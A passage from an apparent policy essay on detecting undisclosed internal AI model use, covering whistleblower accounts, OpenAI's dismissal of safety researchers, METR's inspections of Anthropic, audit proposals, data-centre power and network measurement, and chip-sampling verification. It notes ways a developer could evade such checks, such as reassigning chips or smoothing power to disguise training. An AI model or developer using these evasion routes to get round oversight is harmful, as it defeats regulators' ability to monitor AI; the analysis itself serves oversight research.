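The number of sources makes it unlikely that one disgruntled employee invented the story. It supports the technical claims less strongly, because colleagues may repeat the same rumour and readers cannot tell how many of them had worked with the models. Some of the models' abilities are easier to check. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. But the proof does not show that such models evade their monitors, and the article did not specify which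 internal jobs they were doing.

If companies do keep their best models in-house, staff accounts will become more important, since customers and independent researchers will have nothing to test.

Other employees have spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his resignation letter received more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to support the same bill. The speaker of New York's city council then invited him to testify, according to The Straits Times. Coxon drew far more attention than most document leaks do, but his reported warning was about the race to build more powerful AI, not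 a particular hidden use, so he could give it without revealing a confidential project.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang managed programmes on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was also METR's technical contact while it examined the incident. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had published a letter to OpenAI that raised concerns that the company might have limited the independent audit.

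The researchers and the company gave different accounts of the dismissals:

| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it |
| Balesni | Not specified in press reports | The three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |

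Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal verbally, not in writing, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied any misconduct in their contact with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. They said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with other companies. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators less access.

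OpenAI said in a public statement that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but it did not publish the specific violations.

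Nobody outside the company can determine which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot fairly publish about former employees, and a company that gives evaluators access to secret models needs rules about what staff send them. But because OpenAI has refused to give details, its remaining staff cannot tell what those rules allow. An employee who reads Korbak's claim that he lost his job over conversations that were part of his work may avoid even permitted contact with outsiders, whether or not his account is complete.

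The case also shows a weakness in SB 53. Korbak and Balesni's safety work could well have made them covered employees under the law, but METR is a private organisation and not one of the recipients the law names. An employee therefore takes a greater risk by telling an evaluator about a danger than by telling the attorney general, even though the evaluator may understand the danger better. The researchers might still have a claim if they could show that OpenAI punished them for raising concerns internally about a suspected breach of the law.

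Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for sharing a safety document with outside researchers, although he believed he had removed anything sensitive. He had also written a memo criticising the company's security. The blogger thezvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

### Why staff may not reveal a hidden use

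Few employees may understand the full extent of an undisclosed use of AI. One team might prepare training data with a new model, another might run the computers, and a third might test the model's safety. Someone who maintains the computers may know that an unnamed model is running day and night without knowing what it does, much as Mark Klein could not say what the NSA did with AT&T's traffic.

AI may reduce the number of potential witnesses further. If AI agents write the code and run the experiments, a project that once needed 500 people might need 50. That would cut the chance of exposure within six months from 5.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent under Grimes's formula, even at his highest leak rate. The exact figures are unreliable, but a smaller group gives reporters and regulators fewer people to approach.

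Staff also have a financial reason to stay quiet. An AI researcher's wealth may depend heavily on the company's share price, whereas a police officer's pension does not depend on sales of the Stingray. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, so a $10 million penalty could bring $1 million to $3 million. That might be less than the equity a senior researcher would lose, and the SEC pays only for successful cases under securities law. Wealth can also make it easier to speak out, because a researcher who has already sold some shares can afford to resign.

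An employee who speaks out may not be believed without internal documents like those Snowden leaked, but copying such documents is the clearest breach of contract. A journalist who gets an unsupported tip about an internal model usually has to find more sources or persuade the company to comment.

A regulator with the power to demand records can do more with the same tip. If an employee gave the EU's AI Office a model's internal name and the dates when staff used it, officials would have the specific facts that Kwon and Casper say regulators lack. The office could then ask the company for the relevant logs, so the employee would not have to take any.

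## Inspection and physical measurement

An inspector who already works inside an AI company could examine its logs without waiting for an employee to name a model. Inspectors can learn what a model is doing, but they often see only what the company shows them. Data centres need land, chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can measure some things without the company's permission. These physical measurements are hard to fake but reveal little about how the company uses its AI.

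### METR's pilot with four companies

In the broadest inspection so far, METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February and explains the terms.

METR says all four companies let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave it non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information could be published. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies could not veto. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

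A company could leave the pilot without a public announcement at any time before it approved the release of its information. The public would then not have known that the company had taken part or why it left.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main findings. METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and concedes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

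These terms were better suited to assessing known models than to searching for unknown ones. A company's choice of its most capable model can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, eight days after the assessment period began.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. An inspector who returns every few months can ask about every model used since the last visit, including any the company has retired.

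### A closer look at Anthropic

In its next study, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR looked only at Anthropic and investigated whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers, but could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR interviewed about 15 employees.

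A third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much lighter. METR did all three reviews, but on considerably different terms.

| | Pilot, February–March | Review published in October | Study of Anthropic, August–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could METR try internal models? | Yes | No | No |
| Other evidence | Non-public information on capabilities, use and monitoring | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Test scores, training data, staff interviews, private risk report |
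| The company's control | Redact its own information; leave silently | Veto the review or redact any part | Refuse requests; redact non-public information |

Anthropic made no redactions to the October review but many to the larger study. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence was removed, but have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

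The study also showed how access can expose a difference between a company's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a judgement nobody could have reached from the public version alone.

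Anthropic has offered more access since October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator with this access is much more likely to find a model that Anthropic has not mentioned, although Anthropic still decides how long the arrangement lasts.

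### How far internal models are ahead

METR's study also gave outsiders their best measurement yet of the gap between a company's internal and public models. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, so readers could place internal and public models on one timeline.

According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR listed four unreleased models. One dated from 2022, and Anthropic had trained the other three, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest public model in the comparison, scored 174.5.

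The gap on any one day depends on when the company last released something. Brinton's own calculations from METR's chart, in *If it's not safe for the public*, show that the daily gap averaged about five points from late February to late September 2026, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn a public model. Anthropic estimated in the spring that its scores were rising by about 29 points a year. At that rate, five points is roughly two months of progress.

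Even two months can hide a change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. With the internal models included, the acceleration looks more lasting.

METR published its list on 5 November, about six weeks after the date Brinton gives for staff gaining access to Model 4. But Anthropic supplied the list, and if it had left out a fifth model, the test scores would not have revealed this. METR did see figures for the computing used in different kinds of training, so a large unlisted project might have left a gap in the totals, if those totals were complete.

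### Would an audit find a model nobody mentioned?

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because a company that hides a debt will not put it on the list of debts it hands over. They therefore start from a record the company cannot easily change, such as a bank statement, and check that every payment on it appears in the accounts. An AI auditor could start from the logs of work assigned to chips and check that every large job belongs to a model on the company's list.

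Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that could work this way. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal deployments, and to see how it divides its computing, along with governance records and interviews with staff. They define four assurance levels:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines a particular system, so it would probably miss a model the company did not mention.
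- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information and a view of the whole company. It might find the model if the computing records or an employee's account did not match the company's list.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, which would include concealing an important model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The level that would reliably catch a hidden model therefore still needs research. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. This matters here because an accurate list of models can become incomplete within days.

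A company could also audit itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. Gomez and colleagues think auditing individual unreleased models may be impractical because they change too fast. Audits of the surrounding systems stay valid longer, and cover things like who can use unreleased models and whether the logs record that use.

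An internal audit of this kind would be good at finding a model that a research team had hidden from senior management. It would not help outsiders if the board already knew about the model and wanted to keep it secret. An annual audit would also lag behind development. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so about three would appear between audits. An audit could still find a model that staff had used for four months and then retired, but only if the company had kept the logs.

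annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a register of fingerprints. Before staff could use a new model for anything except safety tests, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact contents, and then wait at least ten days. The auditor could later check whether a model in use matched one on file. A developer that never filed the hash would escape notice unless someone could also examine what its chips were running.

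Another proposal would tie internal use to public release. Dario Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require the model to be available to the public during that time. This rule would make a secret model easier to report, though it would not detect one either. The San Francisco engineer in the earlier example had no clear breach of the law to disclose. Under Patel's rule, using any unreleased model to write training software would be a breach, so California's general whistleblower law could protect her. The drawback is that a company might have to either release a model it considered too dangerous for the public or stop using it for research.

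Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is sceptical of the language of auditing. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies do not yet make standard claims about safety that an auditor could prove true or false. This is a strong objection to having an auditor certify that a model is safe. It is a weaker objection to auditing for hidden models, because someone could check the claim that "these are all the models our staff used last quarter".

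### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulation is a useful comparison because inspectors can enter a plant without being invited. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. Federal rules require the operator to give them office space and immediate access to the site. The operator's staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. The commission limits how long inspectors can stay at one plant so that they do not grow too close to the people they supervise.

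Anthropic's "employee-like access" resembles this in daily practice but is quite different legally. The company chooses to grant the access and can redact what the evaluators write, whereas a nuclear operator has no such choice and the commission can shut down its plant.

Inspectors stationed permanently at a site can miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. The cavity had been growing for years while inspectors worked there. The operating company later agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

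A hidden AI model is also much easier to move than a reactor, because engineers can copy its files to another data centre. An inspector in a San Francisco office would not notice a model running in Texas without access to the right logs.

The International Atomic Energy Agency faced a closer equivalent of this problem in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on an undeclared weapons programme in other buildings on the same site. The agency later gained wider powers to visit undeclared places and to take samples, which can reveal work with uranium because it leaves particles that are difficult to clean up. Computing leaves no such particles, but it uses electricity and produces heat.

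### What outsiders can see of a data centre

In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched *Frontier Data Centers*, a collection of estimates for the largest AI sites based on satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the researchers can estimate a site's capacity by counting and measuring the fans in its cooling equipment. Repeated images also show when new buildings start operating. Like the volunteers who tracked FBI aircraft, the researchers use public sources and need no permission from the people they are watching.

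Physical measurements can contradict an official account. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis, Tennessee, said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, commissioned aerial thermal images, which showed heat coming from at least 33. The images were good evidence about the turbines but contained no information about the AI models the turbines powered.

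Chip sales offer a second estimate. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes its revenue from data centres, and analysts can divide this by a typical chip price to estimate how many chips it has sold. It is harder to work out who uses them, because many buyers are cloud companies that rent them to others.

Company accounts come closer to showing use. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated from reported financial figures that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing the previous year, with roughly $5 billion going to research and $2 billion to serving users. Only a minority of the research spending went to the final training of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models and other work, which the figures do not separate. An outsider could tell that much of the computing was not used to serve customers, but not whether any of it went to a concealed model.

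Total power has the same limitation. A chip answering a customer's question does the same kind of arithmetic as one running an internal agent, and uses about as much electricity.

### Five per cent of a large site

The company Crusoe has built a data centre in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's Stargate project, with a design capacity of 1,200 megawatts. Nothing suggests that the site hosts a secret model, but suppose a developer used 5 per cent of a site that size to run one.

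The calculation assumes that a modern Nvidia chip uses about 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. At its rated speed, the chip performs about 5 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, of which perhaps 10 per cent are useful when it generates text. The calculation also assumes that the hidden model uses 400 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) to produce each token (a word or part of a word), with about two operations per parameter for each token.

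| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power for the hidden model | 5% of 1,200 MW | 60 MW |
| Chips it occupies | 60 MW ÷ 2.5 kW | 24,000 of 480,000 |
| Speed of each chip | (5 × 10^15 × 10%) ÷ (2 × 400 billion) | 625 tokens a second |
| Agents per chip | 625 ÷ 50 tokens a second for each agent | 12.5 |
| Agents running at once | 24,000 × 12.5 | 300,000 |

The last figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because the model's size and the chips' efficiency are guesses. Even 30,000 agents working day and night would be a very large research staff. The same 24,000 chips could instead train a new model. At a useful speed of 10^15 operations a second each, they would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 48 days.

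A satellite would not reveal the hidden 5 per cent of the site's capacity. If an estimate of the total capacity were off by 10 per cent, the error would be twice as large as the hidden share.

An official who could read the electricity company's meter would have far more accurate figures. If the site's daily consumption normally varies by about 5 per cent around its average, because of the weather, repairs and customer demand, an extra 60 megawatts on one day would look like ordinary variation. Averaged over 30 days, random variation would shrink to 5 ÷ √30, or about 0.9 per cent, and a lasting increase of 5 per cent would be obvious. In practice the days are not independent, since a heatwave or a popular new product can raise consumption for weeks. An official who noticed the increase would still not know whether it came from a secret model or from new customers.

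The developer can also avoid any increase simply by moving 24,000 chips from other work to the hidden model. The site's total consumption then barely changes, and no meter at the gate can detect the difference, however long the official watches.

Many worrying uses would be much smaller. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 of these chips, which could run 900 agents on the same assumptions. The rack would use 180 kilowatts, or 0.015 per cent of the site's power.

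### Telling training from inference

Measurements inside the building can reveal more than total power use, because training a model and running it, called inference, tend to use power differently. In conventional training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and then start again, so their power use rises and falls in step. Inference serves many separate requests, whose peaks and dips in power use partly cancel out.

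Pratyush Patel, Esha Choukse and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in Microsoft's data centres in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*. The training cluster peaked at about 97 per cent of the power available to it, and the inference cluster at about 79 per cent. Power use in the training cluster could swing by more than a third of its capacity within two seconds, compared with less than a tenth in the inference cluster.

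Detailed measurements of power use can identify particular programs. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, monitored one rack of computers at a US national laboratory and recognised known scientific programs with up to 95 per cent accuracy. But they had recorded each program's pattern in advance, and inspectors would have no such recording of a hidden model. A single rack is also far simpler than a site with thousands of them.

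Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from inference. Sudden swings in power use can damage electrical equipment, so operators have good reason to smooth them out with batteries, chip settings or extra calculations during pauses. A developer could use the same methods to disguise a training run. Newer training methods add to the difficulty because a model spends much of its training generating attempts at a task, which is itself inference.

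Measuring network traffic has similar strengths and weaknesses. Training moves enormous amounts of data between chips, so a sensor on the cables inside the building could probably recognise a large training run. Agents writing text produce far less data. The 300,000 agents in the example would produce 15 million tokens a second, which at four bytes each is about 60 megabytes a second, less than a fast home internet connection can carry. An observer outside the building would have little chance of distinguishing that from customers' traffic.

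Even a perfect method of telling training from inference could not distinguish a company's internal use of a model from its customers' use. A model does inference whether it writes code for its developer or answers customers, and the use is internal or external depending on who receives the output.

### Checking what a company declares

A more direct approach is to make the developer declare what every chip is doing and then check a sample of the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed this for large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model held in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about its training runs for an inspector to confirm that the records came from declared ones. Officials would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips outside the system.

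The inspector would not have to check every chip. If a hidden project uses a share *f* of the chips and the inspector picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one that belongs to it is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If an undisclosed project uses 5 per cent of the chips, checking 59 chips at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Unlike the electricity meter, this method works even when the site's total power use stays the same. Small projects require many more checks. To have the same chance of finding the single rack with 900 agents, the inspector would need to check about 20,000 of the site's 480,000 chips, an average of three per rack.

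Researchers have tested parts of such a system. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) showed with small language models that an inspector could catch many kinds of false claim about how a developer had trained a model. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) checked inference by rerunning a model's work on a trusted copy. They could reliably detect the substitution of a more heavily compressed version within 300 tokens of output.

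Both methods need a great deal of cooperation, because the inspector must have the declared model, or secure access to it, and the records needed to repeat the work. The tests can then show that a chip is not running what the developer claimed. Shavit's proposal includes tracking chip sales because the tests cannot find chips the developer did not declare.

Nobody has yet tried a complete verification system at a frontier company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate approaches, which use security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers. They conclude that governments could eventually combine these approaches to check large-scale AI work, but that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the tools.

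### Reports from cloud providers

Many developers rent some of the computers they use. Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rents it from Microsoft and Oracle. These providers know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers should keep such records for regulators and help check what customers report. According to the paper, providers can establish how much computing a job has used, and whether it is large-scale training or inference, without reading the customer's data and mostly from information they already have. Not having to read the data matters because providers promise their customers privacy. Such a promise forced Microsoft to rely on business records when it investigated Unit 8200.

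Officials could compare a provider's report with the developer's own. If the provider reported that the developer had started running inference on 24,000 more chips in February, but the developer's next summary to California mentioned no new model and no growth in use, officials could ask about the discrepancy. The developer could no longer count on such a discrepancy going unnoticed, though it might have an innocent explanation.

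A US executive order in October 2023 required companies to report very large computing clusters to the government, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. That rule would not have covered American developers or the internal use of finished models.

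Provider reports have two gaps. Google and Meta run models in their own data centres, so the provider and the developer are the same company. Some providers have also invested in their customers, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI, and they may be reluctant to report those companies to a regulator.

### Who has to cooperate

Methods that work without the developer's help measure capacity, but identifying a particular use requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

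| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images, permits | Nobody's | A site's size, approximate power and date of opening |
| Chip sales and published accounts | Nobody's, beyond what companies already publish | Total computing and broad categories of spending |
| Electricity meters | The electricity company's | Changes in a site's total consumption |
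| Cloud records | The provider's; the developer's if it owns the site | Chips and hours per customer, and probably the type of work |
| Sensors on chips and cables | The site operator's | Whether chips are probably training or running a model |
| Checks on declared work | The developer's | Whether sampled chips are running what the developer claimed |
| Audits and resident inspectors | The developer's | Which models staff use, for what, and how closely people supervise them |

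Governments have some ways to obtain that cooperation without waiting for a volunteer. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company could tell the government about its internal models in return for access to energy and help with security. A developer that needs another 1,200 megawatts may find this attractive, but a government that badly wants the data centre built could settle for very little information. Mowshowitz has instead urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's November report. A subpoena could recover the evidence that Anthropic redacted, since Congress now knows it exists.
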